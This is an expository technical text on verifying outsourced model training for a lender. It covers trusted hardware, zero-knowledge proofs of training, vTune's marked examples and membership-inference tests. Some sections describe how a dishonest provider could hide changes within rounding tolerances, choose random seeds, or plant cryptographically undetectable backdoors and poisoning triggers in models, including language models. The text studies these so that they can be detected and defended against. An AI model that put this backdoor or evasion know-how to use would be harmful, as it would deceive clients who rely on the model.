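| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Swaps the whole model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
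| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The client can improve its chance of detecting a change if it knows what kind of change to look for. Replaced examples show up in the few blocks where data enter the model. Checking only those blocks raises the chance of catching replaced examples from 35.9% to 97.8%, with half as many checks. A small change to the parameters may affect only one block, so the chance of finding it is no higher than the share of blocks the client checks.

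The protected processor rounds differently from the GPUs, so AFTUNE has to allow a tolerance when it compares results. Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide harmful changes within it. In training, changes had to be far larger than the rounding differences to alter the model's behaviour. AFTUNE can also check individual answers from a model in service. In these checks, deliberate changes can be as small as the rounding differences if the model uses bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit numbers. Recording the answers of the two language models slowed them by 4% to 15%, and checking a block of one answer took between 6 and 27 seconds.

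With AFTUNE, the client has to trust the protected hardware instead of the provider's account of the training. Jin and colleagues assume that nobody breaks into this hardware, although researchers have published attacks on such systems. Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from even one protected GPU, clients lose all the guarantees. AFTUNE uses protected processors instead of protected GPUs, but it relies on the same kind of signed statement.

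## Can a provider prove its training without the client repeating it?

A client that checks training by repeating segments usually leaves most of the run unchecked, and whoever repeats them must see the data and checkpoints or trust protected hardware. A proof of training avoids both problems. As Garg, Goel and colleagues define it in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, such a proof establishes that the provider has a model matching one commitment and a dataset matching another, and that running an agreed training algorithm on the dataset produces the model. The client receives the two commitments, the proof and a description of the algorithm, including the number of steps and the learning rate, but doesn't need to see the model or the data.

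The lender can itself compute the dataset commitment from its 18,000 records. A valid proof would therefore show that the delivered model came from ten passes through those records and no others.

### One training step as equations

The provider first has to turn the training into equations between whole numbers. Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for a large prime *p*, where counting starts again at 0 after *p* − 1. Parameters are usually fractions, so the provider multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds the results to whole numbers.

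Take a model with one parameter, w = 0.5, and one input, x = 0.8. It predicts the probability of repayment as σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the applicant repaid and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of training changes the parameter to

w′ = w + 0.1 · (1 − σ(wx)) · x,

which is about 0.5321. With a scale factor of 1,000, the same step goes as follows:

1. Multiply the parameter by the input: 500 × 800 = 400,000. The product contains the scale factor twice, so divide by 1,000 to get 400.
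2. Look up σ for 400 in a table, which gives 599.
3. Subtract this from 1,000 to get the error, 401. Multiply by the input to get 320,800, then divide by 1,000 and round to 321.
4. Multiply by the learning rate, 100, to get 32,100, then divide and round to 32. The new parameter is 532.

Additions and multiplications are already equations, so they cost little to prove. Division is harder, because it means something different in a finite field. Modulo 7, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZkAudit in which the provider supplies the rounded result *b* of dividing *a* by *c*, together with a remainder *r*, and proves that

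2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For the third step above, this is 642,600 = 2,000 × 321 + 600. Without the limits on the remainder *r*, a dishonest provider could claim any result and choose *r* to make the equation hold.

To prove that a number lies within its limits, the provider shows that it appears in a public table of permitted values. The same method works for functions such as σ, with a table of inputs and outputs. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use a test that covers many values at once. If the provider's values are *sᵢ*, the table entries are *tⱼ*, and the provider used entry *tⱼ* exactly *mⱼ* times, then

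Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

for every β at which the fractions are defined. A value that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for almost every β. The client picks β at random after the provider has committed to its values.

Because of the tables, higher precision makes training slower to prove. For one training image and the MobileNet v2 network, ZkAudit's proving time rose from 47.5 seconds at a scale factor of 4,096 to 328.3 seconds at 32,768. But coarse numbers can stop a model from learning. With a scale factor of 10 in the example above, the change to the parameter rounds to zero and *w* stays at 0.5. Always rounding down instead of to the nearest number also lowered the accuracy of three versions of MobileNet by between 9.6 and 11.3 percentage points.

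Networks that choose among several classes usually need the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. If the exponentials are 0.5 and 1, the probabilities should be one third and two thirds. With a scale factor of 1,000, the provider would divide 500 and 1,000 by 1,500, and rounding would turn the results into 0 and 1. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues multiply the scaled exponentials by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

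### From one equation to a whole run

A step in a real network involves millions of multiplications, and a client that checked each one would be repeating the training. Liao and colleagues use the sumcheck protocol, a standard tool for verifying a long sum with little work. The provider describes its table of numbers by a polynomial *f* in *l* variables, which takes the table's values when every variable is 0 or 1. To prove that the 2ˡ values add up to S:

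1. The provider sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable. It claims that g₁ is what remains of *f* after adding up over all the other variables.
2. The client checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S.
3. The client picks a random number r₁. The provider must now prove that the remaining sum, with the first variable fixed at r₁, equals g₁(r₁).
4. They repeat this for each variable until only one value of *f* is left, which the client checks against the provider's commitment.

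A table of a million numbers takes 20 rounds. If S is false, the provider has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so with a 128-bit prime the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one at the client's random number. The provider is then either caught or has to lie again in the next round. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so the protocol can verify the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the training.

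A single false number in the table changes the polynomial at almost every point, so the client doesn't have to find where the provider cheated. A proof can therefore cover every operation, unlike a spot check.

The provider then has to link the proofs of successive steps, each of which must start from the parameters that the previous one produced. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which links the proofs by recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the provider can prove both that it carried out the second step correctly and that the proof of the first step passes the check. Repeating this for each later step produces one proof for the entire run, and its size and checking time don't grow with the number of steps.

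VeriML, an earlier system for outsourced training, saves work by having the provider prove only steps picked at random. The client no longer has to repeat those steps, but it is as likely to miss a false one as in any other spot check.

### What the proofs cost

Developers have reported these figures:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each | 70 minutes for the run, plus an unmeasured preparatory phase | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds, plus the same phase |
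| ZkAudit | Small recommender system | 3 to 24 seconds per example | 4.6 KB | 0.006 seconds |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier (MobileNet v2) | 48 to 328 seconds per image | 9 KB | 0.01 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier (VGG-11) with 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step of 16 images | 1.63 MB for the run | 0.13 seconds |

The first row matters most for the lender, because logistic regression is a common model for credit decisions. Its basic form is the one-parameter model above with more inputs. Garg and colleagues handle rounding differently. The provider simulates several parties that each hold a share of the data and calculate together. It commits to what each party saw, and the client picks some of the parties at random and inspects what they saw. This avoids much of the work of turning rounding into equations. An earlier attempt by other researchers to prove the training of a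 linear model ran out of memory at 2,000 records.

Training takes about one second, so the measured part of the proof takes roughly 4,200 times as long. Checking the proof also takes longer than training, so a lender that holds the data and knows the procedure would do better to train the model itself. At this scale, a proof is useful mainly when the provider wants to keep its data or model secret. One case Garg and colleagues consider is a company that scores loan applications and is accused of neglecting fairness requirements. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents verifiable training for XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and is another popular choice for tabular data such as loan applications.

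For neural networks, the client saves a lot of work, but the provider takes on much more. At 15 minutes per step, Kaizen would need 500 hours to prove a run of 2,000 steps. Sun, Bai and colleagues report in *zkDL* that their system takes less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, using 64 examples per step. The network designs and proof methods differ, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to proving time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither system had implemented softmax, and that such systems train classifiers with a simpler loss function instead.

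The largest models in this line of work are language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Liao and colleagues proved such training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, one step takes about 250 seconds to prove on an A100 GPU, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. Proving every step of a 2,000-step run would take about 139 hours. With VeriML's approach of proving only a random sample of steps, proving 59 steps would take about four hours and would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that falsified 5% of the run.

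*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims that proofs for complete LoRA runs are already feasible. Its design also commits the provider to the licence of each data source and to limits on how much of each source it uses. But the abstract gives proving times without the model size or hardware, so the times can't be compared with the figures above and only weakly support the claim.

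A client should also check what a "proof of training" proves. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term for a proof that a finished language model reaches a certain score on sequences the auditor chose after the model was committed. They left out the training steps because they consider proving every gradient calculation for a large language model impractical with current techniques.

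### The distance from frontier training

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and it often involves random choices. The largest developers train models with hundreds of billions of parameters over millions of steps, using thousands of GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs with existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

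Existing systems also prove a different calculation from the one GPUs normally perform. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation, while the proofs use scaled whole numbers. A provider that trains in the usual way and then proves the whole-number version ends up with two slightly different models and must deliver the one the proof covers. The loss in quality can be small. On three image datasets, ZkAudit's whole-number training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

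Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove the GPU's own calculations. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results. An auditor would later pick some of these results at random, and the developer would prove that they follow from the committed inputs under the GPU's rounding rules. The researchers estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of a large training run, and that a working prototype is about three years away.

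They haven't built the full system, and they list 13 open problems. They call proving gradient calculations for a million or more parameters the riskiest milestone and say that nobody has done it. Abbaszadeh and colleagues had already reported such a proof for 10 million parameters, but the claim may refer only to proofs of floating-point arithmetic. The design also brings back sampling. An auditor who checks 4,605 entries of a result will almost certainly notice a change that affects 1% of them, but has only a 37% chance of noticing one that affects 0.01%.

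*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes a more theoretical approach and allows both sides to round. The client always accepts an honest provider whose result is within a small distance of the exact answer, and almost always rejects any result beyond a larger distance. A dishonest provider can exploit the permitted error in every round. The researchers prevent these errors from adding up by setting the error limits in reverse order, starting from the final check of the inputs. The number of digits their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations that must happen one after another. Training would be a demanding case because it consists of thousands or millions of sequential steps.

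### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the training was a good idea. Suppose the lender's contract sets the learning rate a thousand times too low. The model barely changes during training and answers "repaid" for almost everyone, yet the provider can prove that it did exactly what the contract required. The proof would also be valid if a clerk had recorded early repayments as defaults. Goldwasser and colleagues raise this objection to relying on proofs of computation alone, and better cryptography can't resolve it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise name manipulated training data as one of ZkAudit's main limitations.

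The lender therefore still needs its acceptance test. Unlike the test, the proof shows that the provider used no other records and changed the parameters only in the agreed steps.

If the provider contributes data of its own, the lender learns little about that data from the commitment alone. ZkAudit lets the client specify a calculation on the committed data, and the provider returns the result with a proof that the calculation used the same data as the training. For example, a photographer could ask whether any training image closely resembles one of theirs. This check cost about $108 on a collection of 1,020 flower pictures. The lender could ask whether any record came from before a certain date or lacked a required field, but it couldn't find out whether the recorded outcomes were true, because the provider could have committed to invented ones.

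### Who chooses the random numbers

Only one model can pass if the data, the starting model, the program and all the random choices are fixed, but many can pass if the provider makes the random choices. The provider could train the model 1,000 times with different random seeds, all according to the contract, and submit a proof for whichever result it prefers. Models that differ only in their seed can score almost the same on an ordinary test and still behave very differently, as McCoy, Min and Linzen found with BERT. A dishonest provider might also choose the random numbers to plant a backdoor.

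The client can prevent this by supplying the seed after the provider has committed to everything else. If the provider knew the seed earlier, it could try small changes to the data until the result suited it. The program must then use a fixed rule to derive every random choice from the seed, including the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples. The proof must cover that rule.

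The provider may worry that the client will pick a seed that produces a bad model, as an excuse not to pay. The two sides can then generate the seed together:

1. The provider commits to the data, the starting model and the program. It also picks a random string and sends the client its hash.
2. The client picks a random string of the same length and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider reveals its own string, and the client checks it against the hash.
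4. They compare the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

The seed is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random. But the provider learns the seed before the client does, so it could refuse to reveal its string if it dislikes the seed. The contract should treat a refusal as a failed delivery. It should also limit restarts, because a provider that can blame a crash and ask for a new seed can again choose among several seeds.

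ZkAudit sets the order of the training data using random numbers from a public source that neither side controls. Before that, the provider has to publish the commitments to its examples in sorted order, so it can't influence the result by arranging them. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues needs no outside source, but it lets the provider freely choose a 32-bit number, which gives it about 4.3 billion possible seeds. Testing each one with a full training run would take far too much computation, but a provider could try a few dozen.

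### When the client has no procedure to prescribe

Everything so far assumes that the two sides have agreed on a training procedure. A client that hires a provider for its expertise has no procedure to offer. The provider could write one and prove that the training followed it, but the client couldn't tell whether the procedure was good.

The provider may not want to disclose its training process either. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training don't hide this process, often a trade secret, because anyone who checks a proof needs to know what it proves. ZkAudit keeps the parameters secret but reveals the network's design. In the proposal of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor sees only a hash of the training procedure. That protects the provider, but a client would learn only that the provider followed some procedure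 it had fixed in advance.

Much of a provider's expertise also lies outside the final training run. Its staff clean the data, correct labels and try different settings until one works well. A proof of the final run covers none of this. The provider could commit to a list of 50 settings and a rule for choosing among the results, then prove all 50 runs, but this would take about 50 times as long as proving one. With Kaizen and 2,000 steps per run, that is 25,000 hours, or almost three years on one machine. Staff who adjust their plans after each result can't write such a list beforehand. When staff work this way, testing the finished model against a simpler one the client trained is more useful to the client than a proof of how the provider trained it.

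## Can marked examples show that the client's data was used?

For a large model, a proof covering every step of training would take the provider far too long to produce. A client that only wants evidence that the provider used its data at all can add a few marked examples to the dataset before handing it over. Each example has an odd phrase in the question and another odd but harmless phrase in the answer. A model trained on them learns to connect the two phrases, while any other model has almost no chance of answering the first with the second, so the client can check the finished model with about ten questions. The check would expose a provider that billed the client for training and returned the base model unchanged.

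Distributed computing has a check that works on the same principle as hiding letters with known labels in query delegation. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) covers projects that split a large computation among many people's computers and pay for each share. Suppose a client has lost a password and knows only its hash. It sends each participant a million candidates to hash and compare with it. Hardly anyone will find the password, so a participant could report failure without doing any work. The client therefore hashes ten candidates from each list itself and sends the participant those ten hashes along with the real one, without saying which is which. A participant who tries only half the list has about a one in a thousand chance of finding all ten.

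### How vTune marks a dataset

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *vTune*, apply the idea to fine-tuned language models:

1. The client shows some of its examples to a strong language model, which writes a prompt for generating unusual text on the same subject.
2. A second model follows that prompt and produces two phrases, choosing its words partly at random. The first phrase, the trigger, must reach a minimum length. The second, the signature, must be too improbable to guess.
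3. The client copies some randomly chosen examples. It adds the trigger to the end of each copied question and puts the signature in front of the answer, which otherwise stays the same.
4. It shuffles the copies into the dataset and sends everything to the provider.
5. When the model is ready, the client submits marked questions and counts the answers that begin with the signature.

One phrase they generated was "Intricate flavorfulness and nice textures are concerted". They typically added 50 marked examples to a dataset of 10,000, and the model passed if the signature appeared for at least 10% of the marked questions. Ten questions were enough to detect the signature in every case they studied. In a workshop version of the paper, Zhang, Potti and Goldblum (2024) gave the typical cost as $1 to $3. This check needs no checkpoints or records from the provider, unlike a check that repeats parts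 of the training.

### Calculating the p-value

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if the provider didn't train on the marks. If each marked question independently has probability *p* of producing its signature by chance, the client can calculate the p-value with the binomial formula, as it does for errors on held-out records.

To find *p*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues imagine a cheat who knows the signature's length and how the client generated it, but not the signature itself. The cheat's best strategy is to have the model always answer with the most likely phrase, so *p* is the probability of that phrase.

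In vTune, however, the questions aren't independent, because they all share one signature. A provider that guessed the signature would pass on every question. The p-value is therefore *p* itself, no matter how many questions the client asks. The published p-values, between about 10⁻³³ and 10⁻⁴⁵, are values of *p*.

These values are uncertain because nobody can search all possible phrases for the most likely one. The researchers generated 1,600 phrases per dataset and took the highest probability among them, so they could have missed a much likelier phrase. By the 3/n rule, 1,600 draws rule out, with 95% confidence, only a phrase with a probability above about 0.19%. The signature is still strong evidence against a provider that returned the base model, since the base models gave the signatures a probability that the computer rounded to zero. But 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a proven limit on a guesser's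 chance of success, and the researchers leave an exact limit to future work.

The client can get an exact p-value by drawing its signatures at random from a list. Suppose the lender marks the training data for its complaint-reply model with ten signatures, each with its own trigger, and draws each one from a separate list of 1,000 phrases. If the provider ignored the marks, each signature has at most a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, so the probability that three or more appear is about

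120 × 0.001³ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in 8 million.

The lender's loan classifier has only two possible answers, so it can't produce an unusual phrase. The lender could instead add 30 invented applications with a branch code that doesn't exist and label each by tossing a coin. A model that never saw them would have a 0.016% chance of matching 25 or more of the labels. But a simple model may be unable to memorise 30 coin tosses even if the provider trained on them, so a lower score would be weak evidence that the data wasn't used. There is also a risk that someone who learned the code might use it to get a loan approved.

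### Detection rates and task quality

Zhang, Pal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all small by current standards, with LoRA. For two of the models, the signature appeared in these shares of the marked questions:

| Dataset | Examples | Marked examples | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 10,000 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 10,000 | 50 | 93% | 98% |
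| Conversations with GPT-4 | 15,000 | 470 | 99% | 100% |
| Questions on Wikipedia passages | 87,400 | 437 | 88% | 99% |
| Summaries of Japanese news | 7,200 | 36 | 61% | 36% |
| Medical exam questions | 10,200 | 51 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | 10,050 | 50 | 92% | 60% |

All 14 results are well above the 10% needed to pass. On the recipe data, Gemma never produced the signature when the dataset had only one or two marked examples. With five, it always did, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

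The method also works if the provider doesn't share the model's parameters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, using 1,500 examples at a time, and every marked question produced the signature.

The marks had no clear effect on the quality of the models' other answers. Llama 2 7B answered 40.1% of medical exam questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.8% after fine-tuning with marks. Gemma's score rose from 26.1% to 32.9%, though there is no obvious reason why marks would help. On Japanese summaries, Llama's average score fell by a quarter while Gemma's rose by about a third. These large swings suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, so the comparison could easily have missed a loss of a point or two. None of 100 ordinary questions produced the signature, but the true rate of accidental signatures could still be as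 high as 3%.

### How much of the data, and for how long?

If the signature appears, the provider trained on at least some of the marked examples, but it may have used little else. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that a provider training on a random part of a dataset of 10,000 examples, 50 of them marked, would need about 51% of the data for an even chance of including half the marks. They assume that a model produces the signature only for marked questions it has seen. The provider might need much less data, because all the marked questions share one trigger, and five copies were enough on the recipe data. A random tenth of the dataset has a 57% chance of containing at least five marked examples, and a model trained on that tenth might produce the signature for all 50. The hidden hashes in the password search are better evidence of how much work was done, because finding one doesn't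 help a participant find the others.

The lender could learn more by giving each year of its letters a separate trigger and signature, with at least five copies of each. If one signature is missing, the provider may have left out that year. The test wouldn't show whether the provider had added data of its own. It also can't distinguish LoRA from training all the parameters, as the researchers acknowledge.

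The signature is also weak evidence of how long the training ran, because models often learn it early. After one pass through the data, Llama 2 7B produced it for at least 98% of the marked questions on five of the seven datasets. On the other two, the model never produced the signature, so an honest provider contracted for one pass would have failed the test. The paper's text puts the rate above 50% within three passes on every dataset, but its tables show 19% for Gemma and 5% for Llama on the Japanese summaries after three passes.

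On the mathematics data, Gemma's rate was 0% after one pass, 2% after two, 58% after three and 86% after four. A client that knew these figures beforehand could tell one pass from four, but it would have to train the model itself to get them.

### Do the marks stay secret?

The test fails if the provider can find the marked examples, since it could then train on those alone. Zhang, Pal and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to search the datasets for unusual or repeating patterns. It found the marks in one of 11 trials, in which they made up 10 of 100 examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence of what a provider could find today. A client should search its own marked dataset with a current model before sending it.

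The researchers also measured how much the marks stand out through repeated wording, by calculating how much of a dataset a provider would have to include before reaching a marked example. Across five datasets, this share ranged from 0.5% to all of the data, depending on the dataset and the search settings. They consider such a search unreliable because the provider wouldn't know which settings to choose. But the low figures show that the marks weren't well hidden in every dataset.

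A marked phrase that a language model wrote for the dataset blends in better than one drawn from a general list, but its probability is harder to calculate, which can make it difficult to get an exact p-value. An honest provider might also delete the marked examples while cleaning the data because they look like errors, so the contract should require the provider to report any examples it removes.

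If the model runs on the provider's machines, the client reveals the trigger to the provider by asking the first marked question. The provider should therefore commit to the model before the test, as with held-out records, and the client needs new marks to test a later model.

### Traces in unmarked data

A client that didn't mark its data can look for other traces of training. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to detect whether a given record was in a classifier's training data, using differences between the classifier's outputs on training records and on other records. They showed that this can work on classifiers trained by commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. Many later tests use the model's loss, which is usually lower on examples from its training data.

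A low loss may also just mean that a record is easy to predict. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test is convincing only if one knows how often it would give a positive result for a provider that hadn't used the record. Measuring this rate requires training models without the record, which outsiders can't do for a large commercial model. Many researchers instead try the test on texts written after the model's training data were collected. These texts may have a high loss because they describe recent events, so the test may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones.

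Similar records also cause false alarms. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests often misclassify records that closely resemble a training record as training records. A provider that trained on another lender's similar loans might therefore seem to have used this lender's loans.

Recent results on language models are also discouraging. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They compared training texts with other texts that closely matched them in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a test scores a random training text higher than a random other text. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best tests averaged 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC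 of some tests moved by up to 0.42, so a test can look excellent or useless depending on how the texts are chosen.

A negative result is also weak evidence. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares OLMo 2 training runs with the same seed and the same data except for some substituted documents, which isolates the effect of those documents on the model. The paper points out that a test may perform poorly because it misses evidence that training did leave.

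### Random choice as a remedy

If the client chooses part of the data at random, it can limit false alarms without training any models. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later ranks all one billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the provider never used the article, the publisher's number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 1,000 with the lowest loss, because it was chosen at random. Unlike a vTune signature, the number doesn't have to appear in the model's output, so this test can detect weaker traces.

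The lender can use its held-out set in the same way if it chose at random which 18,000 of its 20,000 records to send. A model that never saw any of the 20,000 should do about equally well on both groups. Suppose its error rate is 5% on the 18,000 records and 8% on the 2,000 held-out ones. Fewer than one random split in a million would produce such a large gap if the model had seen none of the records. The gap is therefore strong evidence that the provider used the data, though not that it used any particular record. If the provider used the data but avoided overfitting, there would be little or no gap.

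Weak membership tests also become more useful when the client compares whole groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 means the two groups' averages differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation. With 100 randomly chosen records in each group, that is more than four times the standard error of the difference. But most of these tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which a provider may not disclose.

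## What can still be wrong with a model that passes?

A fault that affects one input in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 random tests. In the lender's 2,000 held-out records, the chance is 0.2%. The lender would need about three million records for a 95% chance of including one affected application. Even then, it might not notice the fault, because its model already gives the wrong answer for about 8% of applicants.

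If the fault is an accident, the lender can probably tolerate it. With 50,000 applications a year, the lender would receive an affected one about once every 20 years. If each led to a bad loan that cost 5,000 euros, the fault would cost an average of 250 euros a year.

This calculation fails if the provider placed the fault deliberately. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it, so its frequency among ordinary applications no longer limits the harm. A hundred people who buy the trigger and never repay would cost the lender 500,000 euros. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a provider that sells such a trigger to a bank's loan applicants. In an example from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a tax authority uses an outsourced model to decide which returns a human auditor should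 examine. The provider could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass, and the model could still be 90% accurate on random returns.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. If the client can only send inputs to the model and read the answers, the proof covers any model, and no efficient test will find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the same model without the backdoor. If the client also has the parameters and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple training methods, such as one for networks with a single hidden layer.

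Robustness tests, which check whether small changes to an input flip the answer, have the same weakness. If a training method that normally produces robust models allows an undetectable backdoor, a provider can deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has some small change that flips the answer.

The theorem depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. It doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable or that any model on the market contains one, and it leaves open whether a provider could hide a backdoor equally well in a large modern network that the client can fully inspect. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend undetectability to modern networks. If the client prescribes the training procedure, a proof of training with jointly chosen random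 numbers would block backdoors that depend on manipulated randomness.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence only the labels of training examples can't achieve the same secrecy. Such an attacker relies on the examples to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no case in which the backdoor worked but the defender couldn't reconstruct it.

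This result is more useful against someone who tampered with the lender's records than against a dishonest provider, who controls the rest of the training too. The defender also needs full access to the model and a collection of known triggers, which a client with only suspicions won't have.

### Correcting a program without finding its errors

A client can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s for getting reliable answers from an unreliable program.

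Take a program that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, starting again at 0 after n − 1. It gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program three questions:

1. What is x + u?
2. What is y − u?
3. What is the sum of those two answers?

The random number *u* cancels out, because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. With n = 100, x = 37 and y = 85, the right answer is 22. If *u* is 50, a correct program returns 87, 35 and 22. If *u* is 91, it returns 28, 94 and 22.

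Each question has a 15% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the chance that at least one of the three does is at most 45%. More than half of attempts therefore succeed, and the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the majority answer. If the three errors are independent, a single attempt fails about 39% of the time. The majority of 101 attempts is then wrong about 1% of the time, and the majority of 301 attempts about 0.003% of the time. The user therefore gets 22 even if the program is wrong every time someone asks it for 37 + 85 directly.

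This version works only if the errors are scattered at random. Every attempt at this sum begins by adding something to 37, so a saboteur could make every sum that starts with 37 come out one too high. That would spoil only 1% of additions, but almost every attempt would give 23. The method can withstand a deliberate attack only if each question looks like a random draw from all possible questions.

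### Recovering a prediction from random inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that is accurate on average but may be rigged on particular inputs. To get an answer for one input, the client asks the model about random other inputs, on which it is usually right, and calculates the answer from its responses. This works only if the correct answers to different inputs are related in a known way, so whether the client can use it depends on the ground truth, the real connection between inputs and correct outputs.

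The simplest case is a ground truth that is close to linear, which means that the correct output is nearly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose the lender accepts used cars as security and wants a model that estimates a car's price from 20 measurements, such as age and mileage. To price a particular car, it would proceed as follows:

1. It picks two random sets of measurements that lie on a straight line with those of the car. Each set, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range.
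2. It asks the model for both prices.
3. It draws a straight line through the two prices and extends it to the car in question.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median result.

Suppose the two points lie at distances of 0.90 and 0.95 from the car, and the model prices them at 11,800 and 11,900 euros. The price rises by 2,000 euros per unit of distance, so the estimate for the car itself is 10,000 euros. This estimate doesn't use the model's answer for the car itself, so rigging only that answer has no effect. If the provider rigged 1% of all possible cars, at most 2% of the pairs contain a rigged price, which barely affects the median.

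Randomised smoothing, an older defence, runs the model on inputs close to the one in question. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a version of it for backdoors and found that the client must know how much the trigger changes an input. A provider can also rig the model's answers to all the inputs around a chosen one without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. If the client instead used inputs from the whole range, the provider would have to rig so many answers that the held-out score would fall.

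### What the client gets

A dishonest provider exploits underspecification by picking, from the many models that tie on the held-out set, one that serves its own purposes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore define a canonical model, which depends on the ground truth and the client's method but not on the model the provider delivered. The security guarantee is that the client ends up with nearly the same answers as the canonical model would give, whichever sufficiently accurate model the provider delivers. Those answers are accurate on average, but any single one may still be wrong.

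The client has to establish that the delivered model is accurate enough, which it can do with an ordinary acceptance test. It also has to assume that the ground truth has the required form. The provider can't influence that form, but if the assumption is false, the guarantee doesn't hold.

For linear ground truths, the client needs no labelled examples for the correction itself. The number of times it queries the model depends on the permitted risk of failure but not on the number of inputs. Learning a linear function from scratch would require a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

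The drawback is a loss of precision. If all combinations of 20 measurements within a ball are equally likely, only about one in a million lies within half the radius of the centre. For a car near the centre, both random points are therefore usually far from the car and fairly close to each other, so small errors in their prices tilt the line a lot. In the example above, if the model is off by only 10 euros on each point and gives 11,810 and 11,890 euros, the car's calculated price rises to 10,370 euros.

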